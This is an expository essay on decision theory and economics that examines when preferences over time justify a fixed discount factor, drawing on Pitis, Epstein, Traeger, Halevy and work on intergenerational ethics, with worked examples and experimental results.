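Allowing N and K to differ makes the axiom much stronger. The chooser then has to weigh the difference between L and M against a difference between N and K that doesn't depend on the beginning. Changing the beginning must never change which option the chooser prefers, so it can't enlarge or shrink the difference between L and M.

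The proof that m = 1 starts from a trivial indifference. An even chance of τ or ε is as good as an even chance of ε or τ. By the axiom, the chooser is still indifferent if we put a step t in front of τ on one side and in front of ε on the other:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ,

where ~ means indifference. In terms of the recursion, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 unless everything that can follow t has utility 0. A person who discounts by 0.9 breaks this indifference. If t is a bad day and τ a good one, the left side is worth 0.45 to her and the right side 0.5, because τ has to wait only on the left.

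The argument needs a comparison between a one-step beginning and an empty one. If we keep memorylessness but apply the additivity axiom only to beginnings of exactly one step, we get a common factor that need not be 1. The derivation takes two lines. Let D = u(L) − u(M) and E = u(K) − u(N). For single steps t1 and t2, the restricted axiom and the recursion give

m(t1)pD ≥ (1 − p)E exactly when m(t2)pD ≥ (1 − p)E.

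If m(t1) and m(t2) differed, we could choose lotteries that make D and E positive, then choose p so that (1 − p)E lies between m(t1)pD and m(t2)pD. One inequality would then hold and the other would fail.

Hence m(t1) = m(t2). Nothing forces the common value to be 1, because both beginnings delay L and M by one step.

This derivation does not guarantee a single factor when the steps lead to different states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare only beginnings that end in the same state, so the restricted axiom gives one factor for each state in which a step can end. If we describe a good day as arriving in state G and a bad day as arriving in state B, the variable factor passes the test, because its multiplier depends only on the state of arrival. To get one factor for all steps, we also have to compare steps that end in different states. This makes sense only if the same continuations can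 follow all of them, as they can when any kind of day may follow any other.

### Steps that only seem to need different factors

Before rejecting a single discount factor, one should check that the steps are the same length. Someone who discounts by 0.9 a year has a factor of about 0.991 for a one-month step. If some steps last a month and others a year, their factors differ even though she discounts time at a constant rate. One can correct for this by dividing time into equal steps, or by raising one factor to the power of each step's length. Pitis also points out how sensitive values are to the factor. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward received forever by more than 10 per cent, so even small errors in matching factors to steps can matter.

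Multipliers can also differ because the description leaves out a risk. Suppose a day's climbing is more likely to kill a person than a day's reading. If the trajectories do not record death, the climbing day seems to have a lower multiplier, because she is less likely to reach the days after it. If they do record it, the same factor may fit both days. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave discounting out of their model and note that a chance of termination can reproduce it. If the process would otherwise never end, a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step has the same effect on expected totals as a discount factor of 0.9. Their additivity axiom is therefore compatible with a discount factor that stands for such a risk.

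### A case that no single factor fits

Pitis gives an example in which different lengths and hidden risks are not the explanation. A walker follows the side of a cliff for ever in one direction. There are three parallel paths, and she can jump down from one to the next but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities to some of her options:

| Starting path | What she does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
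| Low | Stays there for ever | 100 |
| Middle | Stays there for ever | 0 |
| Middle | Jumps to the low path at once | 80 |
| Middle | Takes one step, then jumps | 70 |
| High | Stays there for ever | 50 |
| High | Jumps at once, and again at the next step | 70 |
| High | Takes one step, then makes both jumps | 60 |

Suppose a discount factor γ below one fits these utilities and each move has a fixed reward. Taking one step along the middle path and then jumping is worth 70, which must equal the reward for the step plus γ times 80, so the reward is 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step along the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is therefore larger by 10(1 − γ). Staying on a path for ever is worth its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the middle path for ever must be worth 10 more than the high path for ever, whatever γ is, but Pitis assigned it 50 less.

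We can also calculate the required multipliers from the utilities. On the high path, making both jumps immediately is worth 20 more than staying for ever, and making them one step later is worth 10 more than staying. The one-step delay halves the difference, so the multiplier is 0.5. On the middle path, a one-step delay reduces the difference from 80 to 70, so the multiplier is 0.875. With these multipliers and suitable rewards, the recursion reproduces every number in the table, and the preferences satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms.

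The example proves that Pitis's axioms do not imply a fixed factor. Pitis assigned the utilities himself, so the example does not show that anyone has such preferences. He says only that nothing about them looks irrational at a glance. A defender of the fixed factor may reply that it is odd for a step along the high path to halve the importance of everything after it. The experiments on correlation are better evidence about people, because anyone who has memoryless preferences and is averse to correlation between good days must have multipliers that vary.

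### What a fixed factor can still get right

A defender of fixed discounting has a good reply in Pitis's Theorem 6. Let U*(s, a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy, and let U*(s′) be the utility of the best policy from the next state s′. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define the reward as

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where E is the expectation over next states. If the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible, its discounted total is R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], which is U*(s, a). The problem with a fixed factor therefore has the same best policy as the original one, and gives that policy its true utility. Pitis calls it the optimizing MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard decision problem in reinforcement learning).

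For the cliff, γ = 0.9 gives these rewards:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Step along the low path | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 |
| Step along the middle path | −2 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 |
| Step along the high path | −3 |

The best plan from the high path is to make both jumps at once. Its discounted total is −2 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.9 × 100) = 70, as it should be. The fixed factor does no harm if we only need the agent to act optimally in this problem.

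But reproducing the best policy is a weak requirement. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other is enough to make any policy with a single prescribed action in each state optimal. Pitis's rewards also reproduce the value of the best policy, and they do so for every γ. This includes γ = 0, where the agent looks only at its next reward and that reward already contains the value of everything that follows. An economist or a program that infers rewards from optimal behaviour can therefore assume any fixed discount factor and find rewards that fit, so we cannot tell from such behaviour what a person's discount factor is, or even whether she has a single one.

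The rewards in the table can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. They make staying on the middle path forever worth −20 and staying on the high path forever worth −30, but the true utilities are 0 and 50, respectively, so the order is reversed. Pitis considers this potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy and then has to choose among others.

He also derives a formula for the true utility an agent loses when it acts suboptimally in the fixed-factor problem. For a walker who stays on one path forever, the true loss is the loss in the fixed-factor problem multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − m), where m is that path's true multiplier. With γ = 0.9, staying on the high path and staying on the middle path each lose 100 in the fixed-factor problem, compared with the best plan from the same starting point. The true losses are 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle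 one, a difference that an agent comparing only discounted totals cannot detect. A policy with no loss in the fixed-factor problem has no true loss, but reducing the loss in that problem does not always reduce the true loss.

The rewards can also mislead an agent when its options change, because they include the value of the best policy in the original problem. Suppose the walker is on the high path and a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. With the rewards for γ = 0.9, staying on the high path is worth −30, while jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the walker jumps. In one set of true rewards and multipliers that Pitis gives for the cliff, the jump has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 0.9. Jumping and staying on the middle path is then worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2, while staying on the high path is worth 50.

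## Checking that the discount factor is below one

A person can pass every check so far and still give later periods more weight than earlier ones. Suppose she values a fixed number of years by the sum with γ = 1.1. Her utility is additive, and putting the same year in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by 1.1, whatever kind of year it is, so she is memoryless and has a single factor. Over 50 years, the last year counts about 107 times as much as the first, which is unusual but not inconsistent.

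Theorems about finite horizons don't require the discount factor to be below one. Traeger derives a factor that may be less than, equal to or greater than one. The factors in Bowling and colleagues' theorem never exceed one, but only because they assume this at the start.

If her utility is a discounted sum, we can find out whether her discount factor is below one by asking whether she prefers a good day followed by a bad one (GB) or the reverse (BG). The utility of GB minus that of BG is (1 − γ)[v(G) − v(B)], so she prefers the good day first exactly when γ is below one. Her answer shows her preference but not the reason for it. For infinite trajectories, there is an argument that she has to be impatient.

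### Postponing a choice again and again

Pitis attributes the argument to Richard Meyer, who published it in 1976, and to Epstein. It assumes that utility is bounded and starts from the recursion for memoryless preferences, in which each step t has a reward r and a positive multiplier m.

Suppose some step has a multiplier m above one, and take two continuations A and B that differ in utility. Each time we put the step in front of both, the difference in utility is multiplied by m. If m is 1.1 and A and B differ by only 0.01, the difference reaches 1.07 after we do this 49 times. This is impossible if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no multiplier can exceed one.

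If a step's multiplier were exactly one, repeating the step forever would be worth r plus the value of repeating it forever, so r would have to be 0. Putting the step in front of a trajectory would then never change its utility, no matter how many times we did it. But each added repetition brings the trajectory closer to endless repetition, so by continuity its utility must approach that of endless repetition. Every trajectory would therefore be as good as endless repetition, and the person would be indifferent between all of them. Epstein assumes that she is not, so every multiplier is below one.

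The VNM axioms give some support to the assumption of bounded utility. If utility had no upper limit, we could find trajectories worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and build a lottery that yields them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome would add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing this lottery would then be better than any ordinary trajectory, which violates the continuity axiom. This argument doesn't apply if we rank only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, in which case bounded utility needs a separate defence.

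Epstein's main theorem uses a continuity assumption that already makes the remote future unimportant. It requires two trajectories to have similar utilities if they nearly agree for long enough at the start, however different they are later. Epstein shows in an appendix that a weaker assumption is enough for the discount factor to be below one. Continuity can instead require similar utilities only for trajectories that are close at every date, provided we assume directly that utility is bounded and that every outcome changes the value of at least one trajectory when put in front of it.

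Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson studied impatience in choices without risk and could establish it only for some trajectories. Epstein established it for all trajectories, and he took this to support the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience. His proof uses uncertainty rather narrowly, though. Choices among lotteries make differences in utility meaningful, so we can say whether a delay shrinks or enlarges them. The proof does not depend on the future being hard to predict.

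Checking that the discount factor is below one doesn't show how impatient the person is. A factor of 0.999999 satisfies every condition, so an economist who wants to use 0.95 has to get that number from somewhere else.

### A test with even odds

Epstein also tests impatience with the pair of lotteries that measured multipliers earlier, in which a step t delays either continuation A or continuation B, but he gives them even odds. If A is the better continuation, the lottery in which B waits exceeds the one in which A waits in expected utility by

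½[1 − m(t)][u(A) − u(B)],

so the person prefers to let the worse continuation wait exactly when the multiplier of t is below one.

This test can detect a multiplier above one that the choice between GB and BG misses. Suppose that, over a few days, good days have a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1.2, while bad days have a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.6. Then GB is worth 1 and BG is worth 0.6, so the person looks impatient. But if t is a good day, she would rather delay the better continuation, because a good day makes everything after it count for more. Someone who has not yet established that the same factor applies to every step should therefore run the test with several different steps.

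### Steps that cannot be repeated

Pitis objects that the argument from repeated postponement requires an agent to rank trajectories that may be impossible. In his example, it makes no sense for a chess program to evaluate a game in which a player makes the same opening move forever. If a step cannot be repeated forever, the agent need not assign a utility to its endless repetition, and the step may have a multiplier above one.

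Suppose learning to read takes a year and multiplies the value of all later years by 1.2, while every other year has a multiplier of 0.9. A person learns to read at most once, so the 1.2 multiplier cannot make utility grow without limit. Pitis allows multipliers above one as long as his horizon continuity axiom holds. The axiom requires that what the agent does after n steps matter less and less as n grows.

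The objection has less force against the claim that a discounted sum needs a factor below one. When all steps have the same factor γ, postponing A and B by any sequence of n possible steps multiplies the difference between them by γⁿ. If γ is one or more, the difference never shrinks, so horizon continuity fails. This argument requires only that the agent can always face another choice as important as today's, so it doesn't depend on repetition.

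Chess does not need a discount factor below one, because games end. Even a factor above one can give a finite expected total if the process is likely enough to stop at each step. With γ = 1.1 and a 20 per cent chance of ending after each step, a reward at the next step counts 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much in the expected total as the same reward now.

### What identifies the number

In 1982, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simpler kind of choice, between single rewards that each arrive on a known date. Suppose a person prefers larger rewards to smaller ones and earlier rewards to later ones, her preferences are continuous, and postponing two rewards by the same amount never changes how she ranks them. Then her preferences can be represented by γ^t f(x) for some function f, where x is the reward and t is the date. This result assumes impatience, so it cannot justify it.

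Choices between single dated payments also leave the size of γ undetermined. The square of 0.9^t f(x) is 0.81^t f(x)², and squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so a person with γ = 0.9 and f makes the same choices as a person with γ = 0.81 and f². Suppose she is indifferent between 81 euros today and 100 euros tomorrow, and spends money on the day she gets it. If f is the square root of the amount, the factor is 0.9, since 9 = 0.9 × 10. If f is the amount itself, the factor is 0.81. Other positive powers can give any factor between 0 and 1, but never one above 1.

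We can identify the discount factor by asking what single payment today is as good as 100 euros today and another 100 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 and square-root utility, the two rewards are worth 10 + 9 = 19, so the single payment is 19² = 361 euros. With a factor of 0.81 and utility linear in money, it is 100 + 81 = 181 euros.

We can also find the discount factor with lotteries, by asking what chance of 100 euros today is as good to her as 100 euros tomorrow for certain. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, that chance is the discount factor, 90 per cent in the first case and 81 per cent in the second. The two methods agree if her VNM utility is a discounted sum. If they disagree, she may have a curved φ, the function that turns the discounted sum for sure trajectories into her VNM utility. That is one reason Andersen and colleagues' estimates of the discount rate changed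 so much when they varied the shape of φ.

*Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* describes exponential discounting as essentially the representation of the expected utility axioms plus stationarity, citing Fishburn and Rubinstein. That is a fair description for single dated rewards, but not for trajectories in which many things happen, because the saturating total satisfies the VNM axioms and stationarity without being a discounted sum.

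### Gambles over dates

A discounted sum also commits the chooser to an attitude that she may not have noticed. Suppose she will receive one prize worth 1, and every other day is worth 0. A prize on day t is worth γ^t today. With γ = 0.9, we can offer her the prize on day 5 for certain, or on day 1 or day 9 with equal chances. The average date is the same, but the values are not:

| Arrival of the prize | Value |
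|---|---|
| Day 5 for certain | 0.590 |
| Day 1 or day 9, with even odds | 0.644 |

She has to prefer the gamble to getting the prize on day 5 for certain. Moving the prize from day 5 to day 1 gains 0.310, while moving it to day 9 loses only 0.203, because γ^t falls more slowly as t grows. She would also prefer the gamble to any certain date later than about day 4.2. If the prize is replaced by something equally bad, such as a painful operation, the signs reverse and she has to prefer day 5 for certain.

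DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, tested this commitment in an experiment with real payments, and almost all of their subjects violated it. The commitment covers every gamble over dates, so a single choice of the certain date counts as a violation, and some violations may be slips. A person may also prefer a known date because it lets her plan how to use the money, which has nothing to do with the shape of γ^t. Even so, almost universal violation is hard to explain if a discounted sum describes most people's preferences.

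DeJarnette and colleagues show that repairing the theory by curving φ forces a person to violate stochastic impatience. Stochastic impatience means that she prefers a coin flip between the larger prize early and the smaller prize late to a coin flip between the smaller prize early and the larger prize late.

The reason is easy to see within expected utility. A single prize x at date t has utility φ(γ^t f(x)). Write this as h(s), where

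s = t ln γ + ln f(x).

The date and the logarithm of the prize's value enter s additively. Liking gambles over dates means h is convex, so each further unit of s adds at least as much to h as the one before. Stochastic impatience also means h is convex, because pairing the large prize with the early date spreads the two values of s further apart. The two conditions are therefore equivalent if f can vary freely.

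Suppose φ(V) = 1 − exp(−5V) and γ = 0.9. The certain date is now worth 0.948 and the gamble 0.922, so the person prefers certainty. Now suppose a coin toss determines which of two prizes she gets, one with f = 1 and the other with f = 2, and one prize would come today and the other tomorrow. Her expected utility is 0.9944 if the large prize is the one that would come today, and 0.9966 if it is the one that would come tomorrow. She prefers the large prize to be the later one because she cares most about avoiding a prize that is both small and late. Few people would call this preference impatience, though it is not absurd.

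The conflict remains even without constant discounting. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) notes that DeJarnette and colleagues need only "No Future Bias", which lets the discount rate fall with delay, and extends the conflict to preferences that satisfy a much weaker independence axiom. DeJarnette and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the conflict. A person can give up stochastic impatience and keep expected utility with a curved φ, or keep stochastic impatience and apply the independence axiom only within periods.

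### A chance that the future never comes

A constant chance of ending can have the same effect on expected totals as a discount factor. Suppose a person has a 90 per cent chance of surviving from each day to the next, whatever she does, and being dead is worth 0 a day. Her expected total is then the discounted sum with γ = 0.9, even if she weights every day she lives equally. Traeger separates pure time preference from the chance of death or extinction for this reason. If both are present, their factors multiply, so a survival chance of 0.95 and a time preference factor of 0.95 give an overall factor of 0.9025.

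We can separate time preference from the risk of death by asking her to suppose that she will certainly be alive on both days. If only the risk of death made her discount, she will be indifferent between GB and BG. If she has time preference, she will still want the good day first.

The survival reading also makes her liking for gambles on the date of a prize less strange, because the gamble makes her more likely to receive one. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, she has a 59.0 per cent chance of living to receive a prize on day 5, and a 64.4 per cent chance if it is equally likely to come on day 1 or day 9.

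Whether the discount factor represents survival probability or time preference matters when a person can change her risk of death. Suppose every day she lives is worth 1, and a medicine raises her chance of surviving each day from 90 to 95 per cent. The medicine doubles the expected total from 10 to 20. An analyst who treated the factor of 0.9 as time preference would leave it unchanged and miss this benefit. The zero point of v also matters. Adding 1 to the value of every day changes no choice if the risk is fixed, but it makes longer survival more valuable when she can affect the risk.

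The survival argument works only if utility is additive. Suppose instead that her utility is the square root of the number of good days she lives through, and every day is good until she dies. She can expect to live ten days, counting today, but the risk makes this prospect only as good as about 8.2 good days for certain. Putting the discounted sum inside the square root would value it at ten days, because that averages over the risk of death before taking the square root. When φ is curved, we have to include death in the trajectories and calculate expected utility over them.

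The chance of survival also has to be constant and known. If she thinks her daily chance is either 99 or 81 per cent, with even odds, her discount factor for tomorrow is 0.9. But her chance of being alive in ten days is 51 per cent, whereas it would be 35 per cent if she knew her daily chance was 90 per cent. The longer she survives, the more likely her true chance is the higher one, so no single discount factor can match her chances of survival at every date.

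### Caution about totals as a case against time preference

Traeger argues that intertemporal risk aversion rules out time preference altogether. He illustrates this kind of risk aversion with two contracts for a two-year job. The first gives a short vacation in both years. The second gives a long vacation in the first year and none in the second, and we adjust the lengths until the worker is indifferent between the contracts. We then offer her a lottery that takes the first contract and replaces one year of it, chosen at random, with the same year from the second. She gets either a long vacation and then a short one, or a short vacation and then none. She is intertemporally risk averse if she prefers either contract to this lottery. If her VNM utility were a discounted sum, she would be indifferent, since the possible gain and loss are equal.

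His Theorem 5 applies to a finite horizon and combines this strict aversion with six other conditions:

- She satisfies the VNM axioms in each period.
- Her ranking of sure trajectories is additively separable.
- Her preferences are time consistent.
- She ranks gambles in the same way in every period, with any common outcome added at the end to make the horizons equal in length. Traeger calls this risk stationarity.
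- She is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved, as long as she cannot use the information.
- She is not indifferent between all trajectories.

Together these conditions imply that γ = 1 and that φ has the exponential shape of the saturating total.

If φ is smooth, we can see why in a few lines. Let K = −φ″/φ′, which measures how cautious she is at each level of the discounted sum. Two smooth utilities rank all gambles over an amount in the same way only if they have the same K with respect to that amount. Consider gambles that cover all but one of T periods, and let W be their discounted total. If the gamble starts today and is followed by a fixed outcome worth e, her utility is φ(W + γ^(T−1)e). If it starts tomorrow after a fixed outcome worth b, her utility is φ(b + γW). Risk stationarity and time consistency require both to rank gambles over W in the same way, so

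K(W + γ^(T−1)e) = γK(b + γW).

The right side does not change with e, so K must equal the same constant k everywhere. The equation becomes k = γk, so either k = 0, which makes φ a straight line, or γ = 1.

The conflict arises because discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles. With φ(V) = 1 − exp(−V) and γ = 0.9, an even gamble today between 0 and 2 is as good to an agent as a sure 0.566 today. If the whole choice moves to tomorrow, the same gamble is as good to her as a sure 0.600 tomorrow, because the prize of 2 is discounted to 1.8. Her caution therefore depends on when the gamble takes place, which violates risk stationarity. With γ = 1, the delay leaves the stakes unchanged.

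Someone who wants to justify a discounted sum may still have any γ if her utility has passed the test for additivity, because φ is then a straight line and she is not intertemporally risk averse. Traeger calls her position knife-edge, because the slightest curvature in φ would bring the conflict back. The theorem is a serious problem for people who discount and are also averse to correlation, as most subjects in the experiments seem to be.

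Such a person has to give up one of the other conditions. The Epstein–Zin model drops indifference to the timing of information, so the person it describes may pay to hear news earlier or later even when she cannot act on it. Traeger suspects that many economists who use the model do not realise this. Alternatively, she can give up risk stationarity and let her caution, measured in each period's own units, shrink by the factor γ from one period to the next. This seems to me the easier choice for an individual, since someone with many good years behind her might reasonably take more risks, as we have seen. A public agency would find it harder to explain why it is less cautious about the same gamble just because the date is later.

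Over an infinite horizon, Epstein's argument requires γ to be below one, so k = γk holds only if k is 0, which rules out intertemporal risk aversion instead of time preference. Which of the two is ruled out therefore depends on whether the horizon is finite. Traeger defends a finite horizon on the grounds that nobody can predict the effects of a choice forever, and that dropping a future common to all options does not change their ranking in his model.

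Traeger also presents the theorem as support for the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1948 called discounting "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". This goes too far, because the theorem needs strict intertemporal risk aversion as well as consistency. Reason may require consistency, but Traeger's evidence for strict intertemporal risk aversion is how people behave and how readily audiences of economists accept it.

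Even with γ = 1, Traeger's chooser may give less weight to the future in practice, because the future is more uncertain. Suppose φ is 1 − exp(−V), and the values in three successive periods are independent: exactly 1 in the first, 0.5 or 1.5 with even odds in the second, and 0 or 2 with even odds in the third. Each has an expected value of 1, but to her they are as good as sure values of 1, 0.88 and 0.57. These weights do not fall by a constant factor, and reducing the uncertainty raises them. Traeger concludes that policies such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions should be valued more highly when they make the future less uncertain, which a fixed discount factor cannot account for.

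### Whether later well-being deserves less weight

The case against pure time preference is older than the theorems. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, when a person lives cannot affect the value of her happiness, though he allowed for uncertainty about whether future people will exist. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a weak imagination. Traeger also lists Arthur Pigou, Robert Solow, John Broome and Koopmans as opponents of pure time preference, although economists often cite Koopmans's theorem in favour of discounting.

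With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a harm 500 years from now has to be about 152 times as large as one today to count equally. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used a rate of time preference close to zero on ethical grounds. According to Traeger, the economist William Nordhaus showed that the review's social cost of carbon was ten times as high as his own because of its discounting assumptions.

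Asheim and colleagues describe another consequence of discounting, which they call dictatorship of the present. Suppose each generation's well-being lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and one policy leads another by 0.5 in total discounted well-being before generation 29. Generations 29 onwards can change the difference by at most 0.47, so no disaster in that period, however long it lasts, can reverse the ranking. The paper also cites a model of economic growth with an exhaustible resource in which any positive discount rate undermines the well-being of distant generations, even though well-being could be kept from ever falling.

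Defenders of discounting reply that giving all generations equal weight would demand too much of the present one. If a sacrifice of 1,000 units now gave 0.001 units to every later generation, it would be worthwhile once there were more than a million later generations. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that morality cannot require such sacrifices, and that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. I find this convincing as a limit on what we owe, but as Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a limit on sacrifice does not imply that later people matter less. It also would not excuse us for harming them for a trivial gain.

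Partiality doesn't fit a constant factor very well either, because a constant factor reduces the weight by the same proportion from each generation to the next. I may care more about my children than about my great-grandchildren, but I have no comparable reason to prefer the twentieth generation after me to the twenty-first.

Others justify the discount rate by appealing to market interest rates. Those rates are relevant to a government that could invest its money elsewhere. But they mostly reflect how living people trade off their own consumption now against consumption later, so they are poor evidence of how much future people's well-being should count.

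Time preference within a single life raises a different problem, because it need not harm anyone else. A person who chooses a smaller pleasure today over a larger one next year may be imprudent, but it is less clear that she wrongs anyone. If she cares less about her later self because she expects to have changed so much by then, her reason is the change rather than the date, so her discount factor should depend on how much she changes in each period, and that amount may vary.

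### Equal treatment of infinitely many periods

The strongest theoretical support for unequal weights comes from infinite futures. Under equal treatment, exchanging the well-being of finitely many generations leaves a trajectory exactly as good. Under the Pareto principle, making one generation better off and none worse off improves it. Both principles seem modest, but Peter Diamond showed in 1965, with help from Menahem Yaari, that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies both. In Asheim and colleagues' statement of the result, trajectories count as close only if they are close at every date, so the continuity condition does not presuppose that the distant future is unimportant.

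Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra found in 2003 that no function, continuous or not, can assign a number to each trajectory and satisfy both principles.

To see why, let each generation's well-being be either 0 or 1, and suppose there is such a function W. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and match the first with generation 1, the second with generation 2, and so on. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the trajectory in which a generation has well-being 1 if its fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same trajectory with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, W is higher for y(p) than for x(p), so there is a gap between the two values.

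If q is larger than p, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so x(q) has infinitely many more well-off generations than x(p). If the extra generation in y(p) is badly off in x(q), we can swap its well-being with that of one of these additional well-off generations, which leaves W unchanged. After any such swap, some generations are better off than in y(p) and none is worse off. So W is higher for x(q) than for y(p), and the whole gap for q lies above the gap for p.

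This gives a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no fraction lies in two gaps. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist.

Diamond's result follows if well-being can take any value between 0 and 1. Each trajectory would then be exactly as good as some constant trajectory, by continuity and the Pareto principle, and that constant level of well-being would serve as W.

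A VNM utility function assigns a number to each trajectory, so the result applies to it directly. Anyone who satisfies the VNM axioms for infinite trajectories, and thinks that every generation matters, has to care in some cases about which generation gets what. She need not favour earlier generations. She could give the largest weight to generation 100, as long as the weights have a finite sum. Favouring earlier generations by a constant factor requires the other conditions too, in particular memorylessness. Someone who is more confident of equal treatment than of the VNM axioms can keep equal treatment, reject at least one of the axioms, and accept a ranking that no utility function represents.

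With finitely many generations there is no conflict, because the plain sum of their well-being satisfies both principles and the VNM axioms. The same is true if humanity will certainly end but nobody knows when. A planner who thinks each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last can weight the well-being of everyone who ever lives equally, and her expected total is finite as long as well-being is bounded. Her calculation looks like discounting with a factor of 0.999, but she has no time preference. The conflict returns if she gives any positive probability to a future that never ends.

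## Checking that plans are still followed when the time comes

All the conditions so far, like the VNM axioms, concern how a person ranks trajectories on a single day. The axioms don't restrict how that ranking relates to her later ones, so she can satisfy them on both Monday and Thursday and still abandon on Thursday the plan she made on Monday. Time consistency rules this out by linking her rankings at different times.

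### A reversal without new information

Hyperbolic discounting is the standard example of time inconsistency. In its simplest form, it gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay in days), so a reward counts in full today, half as much tomorrow and a third as much the day after. On any given day, a hyperbolic discounter ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards, so her preferences that day satisfy all four VNM axioms.

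Suppose she can have either 10 units of period utility on day 5 or 15 units on day 6. Their values to her change as the dates approach:

| Today | 10 on day 5 | 15 on day 6 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| Day 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Day 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Indifferent |
| Day 5 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10 |

She plans to wait for the 15, but on day 5 she takes the 10. She has learned nothing new, and she still discounts by the same formula.

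The same weights cause no reversal if she attaches them to calendar dates. Day 5 then has a weight of 1/6 and day 6 a weight of 1/7, whatever the date is today. The two options are worth 1.67 and 2.14 on both day 0 and day 5, so she waits as planned.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he gives it less weight because the date is far off, the weight will probably rise as the date approaches, but if he gives it a special weight because 26 September is his birthday, the weight will stay the same. We cannot tell these reasons apart using a theory that holds the present date fixed, which is why, according to Strotz, people commonly overlook the distinction.

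### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Some people prefer a small reward today to a larger one next week, but prefer the larger one if both are a month further away. Researchers have often inferred that these people will change their minds when the month has passed. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points out that the answers are not inconsistent in themselves, and that the inference needs a further assumption. He separates three properties:

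- Stationarity, as before: on any one day, a common delay leaves the ranking of two options unchanged.
- Time invariance: the ranking of two options depends on how far ahead they are, and not on the date on which the person ranks them.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two options with fixed dates is the same on whichever day the person ranks them.

Any two of these imply the third. To prove it, take any two rewards x and y, any two delays a and b, and an earlier day s and a later day s′. The person faces three choices:

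- The near choice, on day s: x after a delay of a, or y after a delay of b.
- The distant choice, also on day s: x on date s′ + a, or y on date s′ + b.
- The revisited choice, on day s′: x on date s′ + a, or y on date s′ + b.

Stationarity means that her near and distant choices always agree. Time invariance means that her near and revisited choices always agree, and time consistency means that her distant and revisited choices always agree. If any two of these properties hold, all three choices are the same, so the third property holds too.

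A person can also have just one of the properties. In the table, today is day 0. The near choice is between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, and the other two choices are both between 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 6.

| How she discounts | Near choice | Distant choice | Revisited choice | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + delay) | 10 | 15 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| 1/(1 + date) | 10 | 15 | 15 | Time consistency only |
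| Factor of 0.9 until day 4, then 0.6 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Stationarity only |
| Factor of 0.9 throughout | 15 | 15 | 15 | All three |

The person whose factor drops to 0.6 is the most important case for anyone who wants to justify a discounted sum. On each day, a discounted sum with a factor below one represents her preferences exactly, so she passes all the other checks. She still breaks her plan, and no set of questions asked on a single day can detect this.

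The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In his example, a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, but she and her future self agree about whether wine on day 10 would be better than no wine. If he is right, an argument from time consistency to exponential discounting relies heavily on time invariance, an assumption people often leave unstated.

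### What people choose when asked twice

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and the amount at which she switched to the later payment measured her impatience. In the first session, she chose between payments today and next week, and between payments four and five weeks ahead. Four weeks later, she chose again for the second pair of dates, without seeing her earlier answers. A coin toss determined which set of answers counted for those dates.

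This design could make people look more consistent than they are, because giving the same answers twice removes the risk from the coin toss. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment in which the students did not know what the second session would involve, and only their answers in that session counted.

The closest study to a replication is *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, by Janssens, Kramer and Swart. They studied 240 adults in farming households in rural Nigeria. Each participant divided ten vouchers between an earlier date and one a month later. They did this once with the earlier date set to the next day and once with it set two months ahead, then chose again when the two months had passed. The vouchers were worth up to about three days' wages in total.

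| Choices | Halevy, first experiment (117 people) | Halevy, second experiment (59) | Nigeria (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Time consistent but not stationary | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Stationary but not time consistent | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither stationary nor time consistent | 31% | 37% | 24% |

Although the studies used very different subjects and methods, in each one about a fifth of the people would have passed a test of stationarity on the first day and then changed their minds.

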